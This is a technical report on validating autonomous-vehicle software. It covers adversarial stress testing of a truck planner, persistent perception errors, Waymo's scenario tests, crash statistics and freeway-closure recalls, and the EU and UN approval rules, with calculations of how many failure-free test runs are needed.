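Passing a replay of the old failures is weak evidence that a repair has worked. When Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to the errors they had found, many of the altered errors no longer caused a failure. A repair that slightly changes when the truck brakes might therefore avoid a recorded failure without fixing the weakness, so the tester should also run a new search on the repaired version. Lee and colleagues developed a variant of the method that runs the old and new software side by side and rewards the adversary for failures that occur only in the new version.

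### Errors that last

The truck's noise model treats the errors at successive steps as independent, given the distance to the car. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption for their aircraft. The adversary can still choose the same error repeatedly, but the model assigns any such sequence a probability near zero.

Suppose a collision requires the perceived position to be at least two standard deviations too far left for 500 steps. If the errors are independent from step to step, the probability of this is 0.023⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸²⁰. If a badly aligned camera causes one error that lasts the whole run, and its size follows the same normal distribution, the probability is 2.3%. The collision, the planner and the size of the error are the same in both cases.

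Searches tend to find lasting errors. For the lunar lander, Delecki and colleagues found two main groups of failures. Both seemed to come from constant offsets in the perceived position and tilt, which made the lander drift. Jerry Lopez, Torc's senior director of safety assurance and a co-author of the truck study, said in FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025) that the company uses stress testing to prepare its planner for blocked cameras, fog, dust and rain. These conditions usually last much longer than one frame.

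Persistent errors also weaken the argument that the noise model is an upper limit. If software averages 25 independent readings, each with a typical error of 2 metres, the error of the average is about 0.4 metres. A sensor with a constant error of 1 metre is well within the 2-metre limit, but averaging leaves its error at 1 metre, which is more than twice as large. A specification meant to guarantee safety therefore has to limit how long errors last as well as how large they are.

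More realistic noise models exist. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes models that predict each sensor error from the previous one, including one trained on drives on European highways. *EMPERROR* (2024) uses a neural network to imitate a camera-based detector. Unlike simple Gaussian noise, it reproduces errors that depend on the surroundings, such as detecting the same object twice. Either kind of model could replace the truck's noise distribution, and the search would then rank lasting errors by how often they really occur.

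### When a search finds nothing

In the other 82 aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it. The 3/n rule does not apply here because the adversary's runs are not drawn from ordinary conditions.

Searches sometimes miss failures that exist. On the lunar lander, the cross-entropy method found none, although plain Monte Carlo had shown that they occur. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, explain that an adversary rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. Their alternative found collisions between a car and a pedestrian that other reinforcement-learning methods missed, without using the distance between the two as a guide.

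A search that finds nothing is more informative if the tester first runs it, with the same budget, on software with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. If it finds the fault, it can at least find others of that kind. Even then, as Katz and colleagues note, stress testing gives no guarantee, because it does not cover every possible scenario.

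### Weighting a failure by how often it happens

To decide which weakness to repair first, a developer needs at least a rough frequency for each pattern. The calculation has the same form as the one for the stopped car:

collisions per kilometre = cut-ins per kilometre × P(error pattern | cut-in) × P(collision | cut-in and pattern).

Suppose a truck meets a similar cut-in every 200 kilometres, the error pattern occurs in one cut-in in 100,000, and half of the cut-ins with the pattern end in a collision. The pattern then causes one collision every 40 million kilometres.

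The fleet's driving logs can supply the first factor. Estimating the third requires new simulations that keep the error pattern and vary everything else, but the factor is large enough that a few hundred runs will do. The second is hard to estimate because the developer must compare the perceived positions with accurate measurements of the true ones. Showing that the pattern occurs in at most one cut-in in 100,000 requires 300,000 recorded cut-ins without it, which means 60 million kilometres of driving.

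Other recordings of nearby vehicles could reduce that distance considerably, but only if the error is no more common during a cut-in. That is doubtful, since a car changing lanes close to the truck may be partly out of view or at an unusual angle.

Adding up the results for all known patterns gives a lower bound on the risk, because it leaves out any pattern the search missed. Scenario sets drawn from human crashes, such as Waymo's, may omit errors that only a machine would make. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) recommends estimating the failure probability from the start, because the same runs also yield examples of failures and identify the most likely of them. For a planner as reliable as Torc's, that estimate would need either a proposal distribution with known probabilities or far more simulations than the 1,000 used to train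 each search.

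## Waymo's scenario tests and its record on the road

Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company that runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, tests its software on a fixed collection of dangerous situations as well as on ordinary driving. The collection starts from what other road users do, such as running a red light or stepping out from behind a van, whereas the searches of the truck's software looked for errors that would defeat one particular planner. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, enough to compare what the tests covered with what went wrong on the road.

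### Choosing the scenarios

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as Waymo used it before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The method covers only urgent conflicts started by another road user. To look for sensor failures and other faults in its own system, Waymo uses separate methods, including hazard analysis and "simulated deployments", which run new software on recordings of past drives.

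Waymo's engineers systematically combine road users, manoeuvres, road layouts and traffic controls, and discard combinations that cannot lead to a conflict or that fall outside the operational design domain. They check the remaining combinations against national crash databases and recordings of human crashes and near-crashes, then add situations from Waymo's own test drives. When Waymo moved from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco, these drives showed that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, so the engineers added pedestrians who break out of a crowd into the car's path, and one who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

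Most of the scenarios use sensor data recorded on a test track, with real vehicles or mannequins. Engineers can later change another car's position or speed to make the conflict more dangerous. They generate the sensor data when staging a scene would be too risky or impractical. Either way, the real perception software processes the data, so the test doesn't need a perception error model or an assumption about independence.

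### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Some conflicts leave no time to react, so a collision in the test is not automatically a failure. Waymo compares its software with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Researchers fitted the model's response time to recordings of human drivers, who respond faster when a hazard develops suddenly. Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best outcome. This makes the model better than any real driver, who must choose one maneuver and is sometimes looking elsewhere.

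The scenarios fall into 35 groups, based on the type of conflict and the other road user. In every group, Waymo's software must have no more collisions than the model, and no more serious collisions. A collision counts as serious if the estimated probability of serious injury reaches 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians and riders. The same limits apply to all vehicle scenarios combined, and to all scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists combined, for whom the model responds faster.

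The software met these criteria in more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo also staged about 70 scenarios on a track, using the same software and soft mannequins, to check that the simulator predicted at least as many collisions as happened on the track. Waymo could not do this check for collisions with other vehicles.

### What the scenarios leave out

Kusano and colleagues state that the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so the test does not estimate a crash rate and the 3/n rule does not apply to it.

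Waymo's choice of difficulty leaves a more serious gap. Waymo concentrates on scenarios that separate a good driver from a slightly slower one, and avoids adding many that the model easily passes. Kusano and colleagues reason that both the model and the software would avoid a collision in the easy ones, but this holds only if the software detects the hazard. An attentive driver would have had time to respond in Tempe, and a stopped car ahead is even easier to avoid. Long series of perception errors matter most in these easy scenarios, which Waymo leaves mainly to its other methods.

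The comparison by group can also hide a rare perception failure. With 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, an average group has about 370. If the detector persistently misses one object in a thousand, a group of that size would contain 0.4 such objects on average, and faster reactions elsewhere in the group could easily make up for a collision caused by missing one. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every possible appearance of an object would take hundreds to thousands of times as many scenarios. They rely on separate tests of the perception system instead.

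Before the driverless launch, Waymo checked how complete its scenario collection was by reviewing 419 simulated collisions, each showing what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing situations. Kusano and colleagues take the result as a sign that most conflicts were already covered, but 25% is a high share to find missing so late, and Waymo would need a new set of collisions to measure how much the additions reduced it.

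### Reconstructed fatal crashes

In a 2021 study, Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and replaced the drivers with their software in simulation. The software avoided all 52 simulated crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of 39 simulated crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind.

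Software doesn't drive drunk or deliberately run red lights, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Responding to another driver's mistake is harder. In a follow-up study of that role, the NIEON model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk, and Waymo's software prevented 93%. Both studies used simulated sensor data, and their scenarios came from human crashes, which don't include crashes that only a machine's perception error would cause.

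Waymo has since changed its methods. Guidelines its safety researchers published in 2025 treat each software release as a separate decision, based on the risk remaining in that version. In February 2026 the company announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. The simulator produces camera and lidar data for events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. This could fill many gaps in the scenario collection if generated images cause the same perception errors as real ones, but it doesn't measure how often the events occur.

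### The 275-million-mile calculation

Road mileage avoids the problem of realism, but deaths are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to prove their safety. They started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the 3/p rule with miles instead of runs:

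3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

That would show, with 95% confidence, that the vehicles' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second.

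Waymo's mileage has almost reached the first figure, but one death may raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. An analyst could exclude this death because the Waymo was standing still, but would then have to exclude similar deaths from the human rate, which would lower the limit and increase the miles required.

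Even a fleet with a fifth of human drivers' death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

The national rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo because it includes rural highways, where crashes are often deadly, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities.

### What the mileage does show

Injury crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers through June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles in five cities. Together, these figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

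The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by auto insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and years. For this study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and read each description to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study covered roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

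| | Waymo's own analysis | Insurance Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Type of crash | Injury | Police-reportable |
| Waymo crashes | About 185 | About 64 |
| Expected with human drivers | About 1,026 | About 203 |
| Reduction | 82% | 68% |
| 95% range | 79% to 85% | 61% to 76% |

(The ranges reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, and assume that the crashes are independent.)

Chance therefore cannot explain either reduction. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers. This is the most relevant result for missed objects, because failing to detect a car ahead for too long would cause this type of crash. Such failures therefore cannot be common, but they could still happen often enough to matter for deaths. A fatal failure that occurs on average once in a billion miles has only a 24% chance of appearing in 270 million miles, but it would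 happen about ten times in ten billion.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely but does not prove one, because a perception failure at high speed might kill someone without having caused lesser injuries in earlier crashes.

Results from one city also transfer poorly to another. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the Institute found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Differences in how often people report crashes may explain part of the gap. Still, the overall figure depends on where the cars drove, and the reduction in a new city could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

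### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such statistics support much weaker conclusions than the headlines suggest. His hardest objection to answer is that many versions of the software drove the 270 million miles, not just the newest. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology makes the same point in Sataua's article. If a release drove 30 million miles without a death before the next one replaced it, those miles would show only that its death rate is at most nine times the human rate. The usual reply is that a company that tests each release against the last will rarely put out a much worse one. That is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from the tests rather than the mileage.

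Koopman also points out that driverless taxis travel some of their miles with no passengers to injure, which could lower the number of injury crashes without any improvement in driving. Empty miles cannot explain the 93% reduction Waymo reports in injury crashes involving pedestrians, or the Institute's result, which does not depend on injuries.

He also questions the human benchmark, because driving during the pandemic was unusual, and warns that companies may report selectively. The Institute's study addresses much of this by comparing data from the same years and using mandatory crash reports, although its mileage data came partly from Waymo. CarScoops adds that human drivers fail to report roughly 32% of injury crashes to the police. This underreporting would make Waymo's advantage larger, unless the benchmark already corrects for it.

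Another objection is that robotaxis cause other drivers to crash by stopping in traffic or braking for objects that aren't there. Frequent needless braking should lead more drivers to rear-end Waymo's cars, but Teoh and colleagues found 40% fewer such crashes. Their study would not include a crash between two other vehicles swerving around a stopped robotaxi.

Finally, remote staff can help a car that gets into difficulty, so the statistics describe the whole service and cannot show how safe the software would be without them. This matters little to a passenger, who relies on the whole service, but it limits the statistics' use for validating a perception system. The human operators in Uber's test cars created a similar limitation.

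### Failures that appeared on the road

Several of Waymo's recalls concern situations that were easy to foresee. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a Waymo that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The car had evidently responded to the bus, so the fault was probably not a missed detection, though the car may have misread the arm. A scenario set could easily include this case. The recall covers only software released from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November, which supports Koopman's point about changing versions.

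In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive onto flooded roads. On faster roads, the car might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In that case the car perceived the hazard but responded wrongly. Engineers could have simulated a flooded lane, but a collection of conflicts that other road users start would not include one.

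The freeway closures are harder to classify. Waymo's cars failed to respond correctly to construction closures in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Quartz (2026) reports two kinds of cause, one involving signs and the other a tendency to give too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The second is a planning error. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) adds that federal regulators found the system did not recognise freeway construction zones, so perception was probably at fault in at least some cases.

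Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". The department noted that the incursions had continued despite the corrective measures.

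Errors of this kind can persist over many frames. A car that drives a quarter of a mile through a closure at 55 mph misjudges the situation for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames at ten frames a second. The errors are also not independent between cars, because the whole fleet runs similar software, so three cars that enter the same closure may all be making the same mistake.

Later in November Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered a total of 4,488 vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. In the second case, the software could have failed to recognise the gesture, or recognised it and made the wrong decision. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA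 software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Under Waymo's 2022 selection rule, closed lanes, flooded roads, school buses and police officers' signals would mostly have counted as too easy to test in large numbers, because an attentive driver would handle them without difficulty. Closures also vary in their arrangement of cones, signs, lorries and ramps, so a test set could include closures and still lack the one that the software mishandles. The 2022 tests for San Francisco and Phoenix did not cover freeways.

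None of the reported freeway incursions caused a collision, so they do not appear in the crash statistics. The lack of collisions is only weak evidence that road workers are safe. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts more than a dozen incursions in the June recall, and the three in November bring the total to at least 16. Even if all the incursions were independent, 16 without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk of up to 17% per incursion.

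Before lifting the ban, California wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones. By the 3/p rule, the cars would have to encounter 3,000 different closures without entering any to show that they enter at most one in a thousand.

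## European and United Nations approval rules: setting a target and a test budget

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle must show that it is safe before selling it, through a procedure called type-approval. California, by contrast, barred Waymo from its freeways only after the company's cars had driven into closed lanes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or along a fixed route, and for cars that park themselves. The rules cover perception failures because they classify a false or missed detection as a source of risk even when no component has broken down.

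Under a small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for automated parking, as a step towards lifting this limit, starting with parking systems. It leaves the general safety criteria unchanged.

### The European criteria and tests

The manufacturer sets its own *acceptance criterion*, the highest level of remaining risk it considers safe enough. From this it derives *validation targets*, the test results that would show that the system meets the criterion. The criterion suggested in a footnote is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. At an average of 25 mph, the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the European figure is nearly three times as strict.

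The figure is not binding, and *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's voluntary guidance, describes it as one example. A manufacturer can instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, and can compare its service with a similar human-driven one, such as a robotaxi with a taxi. The guidance also gives reasons for setting a stricter limit than accident statistics suggest. Drivers in fatal accidents are not typical of competent, careful drivers, and the public may tolerate fewer crashes from automated vehicles.

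The system must not increase the overall risk compared with manual driving, and the manufacturer must also show that it does not increase the risk in any safety-relevant scenario. Preventing more collisions at junctions therefore cannot make up for frequent collisions with stopped vehicles.

Approval cannot rest on simulation alone, because the authority has to carry out or witness physical tests. These include approaching a stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian at up to the system's top speed. They also cover roadworks and police officers' signals, two of the situations behind Waymo's recalls. The European Commission (2025) has since added guidance on these tests, but the regulation does not specify how many times a vehicle has to pass each one. Ten successful stops out of ten would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below about 26%.

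The rule for cars that cut in leaves the detector little time. If the automated vehicle is 60 km/h faster than the car cutting in, it must avoid a collision whenever more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact. This figure assumes braking at 6 m/s² and allows 0.1 seconds to start braking, which is one frame at ten frames a second. In the borderline case, missing the car for another five frames leads to a collision at a relative speed of about 36 km/h. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, which gives the detector about seven frames to find it.

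### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules voted for two regulations on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation 185 is formally still a draft, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027.

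Under the new rules, an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must show this with a safety case based on simulation, track tests and road tests. It must also have an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles after release. According to session records in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. China's representative said its national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

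A guidance document will explain how to meet the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the planned date for its possible adoption. Two European Commission proposals for the document, both from 30 April 2026, differ on statistics. The first, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), encourages manufacturers to use calculations to explain how many people they included in their tests. The second, listed under the same title, concerns tests of the system's fallback response. It removes the references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and asks manufacturers only to justify the number of scenarios.

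### From deaths per hour to simulated runs

By the 3/p rule, showing that a vehicle causes at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years, during which the software could not change.

Simulation can shorten this by testing only the encounters in which the danger arises. The manufacturer first has to convert deaths per hour into a failure probability per encounter:

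p = (target × share of the target) / (encounters per hour × chance that a collision is fatal).

The following inputs for collisions with stopped vehicles are assumptions chosen for illustration, apart from the target:

- **Target:** 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the indicative European figure.
- **Share:** one tenth of the target, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, for collisions with stopped vehicles.
- **Encounters:** one hard encounter per 100 hours, such as a car stopped just beyond a bend.
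- **Severity:** one collision in ten kills someone.

This gives p = 10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵, so at most one hard encounter in 100,000 may end in a collision. Showing this takes 300,000 failure-free runs, and estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ to within 10% takes ten million runs. At 30 seconds a run, a thousand machines would finish the 300,000 runs in two and a half hours and the ten million in three and a half days. Meeting 300,000 hard encounters on the road would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the death rate directly.

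Even a system ten times safer than the limit fails such a test 26% of the time. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by planning from the start for 475,000 runs and allowing at most one collision. The confidence is still 95%, and that system passes 92% of the time. Adding the extra runs only after a collision would not give the same confidence.

The detection performance needed to meet this limit depends on whether misses in successive frames are independent. In the stopped-car argument, 14 misses in 55 frames can cause a crash. If misses are independent, a detector can miss about 6.6% of frames and still meet the limit of 10⁻⁵. But if misses persist from one frame to the next, a detector that never recognises one vehicle in 100,000 is already at the limit, even if it detects every other vehicle in every frame.

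### When the assumptions are wrong

An error in any of the inputs changes the required number of runs by the same factor:

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable failure probability | Failure-free runs to show it | Runs to estimate it within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 million |
| A hard encounter every 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1 million |
| A hard encounter every 10 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 100 million |
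| Three collisions in ten are fatal | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 900,000 | 30 million |
| Every 10 hours, and three in ten fatal | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 million | 300 million |

If hard encounters really happen every 10 hours, a system that only just meets the original limit causes 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the entire target, through collisions with stopped vehicles alone. More simulated runs would not reveal the mistake, because they measure failures per encounter, not how often encounters happen.

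A manufacturer can estimate the encounter rate from driving records. If the records show ten hard encounters in 1,000 hours, the estimated rate is one per 100 hours, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.7 per 100 hours. Using the higher rate to be cautious raises the number of failure-free runs needed from 300,000 to about 510,000. Measuring the rate to within 10% would take about 100 encounters, or 10,000 hours of driving.

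The share of collisions that are fatal is harder to determine. Human crash statistics could understate it, because a person who notices a stopped car late will often brake at least a little before hitting it, while an automated vehicle that never detects the car may hit it at full speed.

Large uncertainty in one input also limits how much extra runs can reduce the overall uncertainty. If the share of fatal collisions is uncertain by 30% and the encounter rate by 10%, the estimated death rate has an overall uncertainty of about 45% after a million runs. Ten million runs reduce this only to about 33%.

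Leaving out the easy encounters may be the most serious error. Salay and colleagues assumed one stopped vehicle every 500 metres in their safety argument. At an average speed of 30 km/h, that makes 6,000 approaches in 100 hours, and in the example above, only one of them is hard. For the others to cause no more collisions in total than the hard one, each would need a failure probability of at most about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. Showing that with plain Monte Carlo takes 1.8 billion failure-free runs, or 1.7 years on a thousand machines. Importance sampling or splitting might need far fewer runs. A manufacturer cannot assume that the easy approaches are safe, because persistent misses matter most there.

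### What the simulator gets wrong

These runs test a simulated vehicle, and a real one may crash where the simulated one does not. Let d be the fraction of encounters in which the simulation ends safely but the real vehicle would crash. Every real crash either also happens in the simulation or belongs to this fraction, so

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + d.

In the example, 300,000 failure-free runs use up the whole allowance of 10⁻⁵ and leave nothing for d. If the manufacturer divides the allowance equally, it needs 600,000 failure-free runs and evidence that d is at most 5 × 10⁻⁶. (To be 95% confident in both claims together, it would need about a quarter more evidence for each.)

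The direct way to limit d is to repeat simulated encounters with a real vehicle and compare the outcomes. By the 3/n rule, this takes 600,000 real encounters, none ending in a crash that the simulator failed to predict. At ten minutes each, they would occupy a test track day and night for more than 11 years. They would also make the simulator unnecessary, because if all 600,000 ended safely, that alone would show that the real failure probability is at most 5 × 10⁻⁶.

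Realistic numbers of track tests support much weaker claims. Waymo staged about 70 scenarios to check its simulator. Even if these had been a random sample of ordinary encounters and the simulator had predicted every outcome correctly, they would only put an upper limit of about 4% on d.

Manufacturers therefore have to limit d indirectly. They can check the parts of a simulation that are easy to measure, such as braking distances, miss rates and the length of detection gaps, and then argue that the simulator combines them correctly. An assumption of independence causes the largest errors in this last step. In the hidden-cause example from the discussion of the Tempe crash, a simulator with the correct miss rate gave the probability of 20 consecutive misses as 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of about 10⁻⁴. If 20 consecutive misses cause a crash, d is about 10⁻⁴, which is about ten times the allowance.

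Comparing the length of real and simulated gaps could expose this error, provided that the recordings cover enough encounters, about 3,000 in that example.

### Judging a simulator's credibility

The European rules require manufacturers to show that their simulator is credible. They have to document its purpose, limits, data and software versions, and its users' training. They also have to check the code for errors, identify which inputs affect the results most, compare the results with real measurements and estimate the remaining uncertainty. Depending on that uncertainty, they have to add a safety margin when they use the results. If a simulation contains random elements, manufacturers must be able to repeat any run exactly, which also helps engineers investigate a collision.

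The regulation's examples of what to compare between simulation and reality include detection rates, speeds and the moment when braking starts, but not the length of detection gaps. A manufacturer could therefore match the real detection rate with a simulator that treats misses as independent, so an assessor should also ask for a comparison of gap lengths.

Ciuffo and colleagues explain that comparing a simulator with reality is not enough, because such comparisons cover a limited range of situations and real data are hard to obtain. They suggest rating the supporting evidence on a scale from 0 to 4, taken from NASA. For input data, 0 means little or no evidence, and 4 means the manufacturer knows all the data and can trace them to the real system. For staff, an engineering or science degree earns a 1, and extensive experience with the particular simulation earns a 4.

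ISO/PAS 34506, an international specification from 2026, divides the assessment of a simulator into its performance, its development process and its use. For missed detections, the performance assessment should cover how long each gap in detection lasts. The assessment of use should prevent a team from testing in fog with a perception error model checked only in clear weather.

Good documentation and experienced staff make many errors less likely, but a credibility score cannot be converted into a value of d. A careful team can still leave out a cause of missed detections because nobody has noticed it. The safety margin has the same weakness, because the manufacturer bases it on known uncertainties.

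### Numbers within a safety case

*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* offers reusable patterns for building a safety case, along with a process for generating the evidence. In the example of stopped vehicles, the main claim would be that collisions with them cause at most 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The case would need separate evidence for the encounter rate, the share of fatal collisions, the simulated failure probability and the accuracy of the simulator.

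There are good reasons not to base approval on a single number. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently detailed accident data may not exist, so manufacturers may have to rely on expert judgement. They recommend combining estimates of the remaining risk with qualitative arguments. Such an estimate can depend heavily on its assumptions, and a single number can hide how uncertain they are. In the table above, the requirement ranges from 30,000 to nine million failure-free runs depending on the assumptions used.

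Under the draft UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they define the human benchmark, a competent and careful driver. The draft similarly does not favour any one approach, so manufacturers could use Waymo's model of an attentive driver, for example.

But without numbers, an assessor cannot tell how much evidence is enough. A manufacturer could describe both 3,000 and three million failure-free runs as extensive testing, although the first supports a limit of only 10⁻³ and the second 10⁻⁶. Numbers also make assumptions easier to criticize. An outside expert who knows that hard encounters happen every 10 hours can quickly correct the calculation above, but would find it much harder to correct a statement that such encounters are rare.

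Ciuffo and colleagues outline three ways to produce the numbers, which manufacturers can combine:

1. Simulate many variations of each scenario, with statistical models of the system's limitations, and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs.
2. Run a particular software version on complete recordings of earlier drives and compare its estimated collision rate with that of human drivers.
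3. Split the target into smaller ones for individual weaknesses and test each separately on the road, if a failure requires several of them at once and they are sufficiently independent.

The first method depends on accurate frequencies and models, and the second on how realistically other road users respond when the new software drives differently from the old. The third can save the most testing but makes the strongest assumption. In the earlier example of two redundant sensors, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures made the required test 100 times as long. A safety case that describes a camera and a lidar as independent without quantifying the correlation between their failures therefore omits the most important number. The manufacturer should have to state the highest correlation at which its argument still holds and present evidence that the real correlation is lower.

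Evidence about individual components is harder to obtain for end-to-end systems, which may not produce a list of detected objects. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether these systems need their own rules, saying it is difficult to see how they reach decisions and to trace the causes of accidents (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and advanced testing methods.

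### Deciding on release and monitoring the fleet

Failing a targeted scenario can be enough to stop a release, even without an estimate of how often that scenario occurs. If the vehicle hits a stopped car that a competent, careful driver would have avoided, engineers should find and fix the cause before release. Passing the scenarios is not enough to justify a release.

That requires the manufacturer to estimate a rate. In the example, 300,000 failure-free runs are enough only if the manufacturer can also defend its assumptions about encounters, severity and the simulator. If it has too few recordings of stopped cars on dark roads, for instance, it could exclude those roads from the operational design domain, or lower the vehicle's speed there until it has more recordings.

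Monitoring can then correct some of the assumptions quickly. At the assumed rate, 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would have about 4,500 hard encounters in the first month, enough to measure the rate to within about 1.5%. The failure probability takes longer to check. If it were 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁵, the fleet would average five or six collisions with stopped vehicles in the first year, with a 99.6% chance of at least one. Confirming the limit of 10⁻⁵ would take five and a half years without a collision. Monitoring would therefore soon reveal a large error, but only after people had been exposed to the added risk.

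European manufacturers must immediately report any collision in which someone needs medical assistance. They must also show every year that the system's performance on the road is consistent with the pre-approval assessment. The vehicle has to record the software version with each safety-relevant event, so the manufacturer can analyse each release separately. This partly answers Koopman's objection to mileage that combines many versions.

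Counting only collisions would miss events such as Waymo's entries into closed lanes, which hurt nobody. Under the European rules, a manufacturer that modifies its system to remove a newly discovered unreasonable risk must report this within a month. The list of reportable events does not specifically mention missed detections.

Near misses can provide an earlier warning. The European Commission tested several indicators on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a crash as more dangerous than normal driving about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. These results may not apply to perception failures, because a human driver who notices a hazard late often turns a crash into a near miss, while a vehicle that never detects the hazard does nothing to avoid it.

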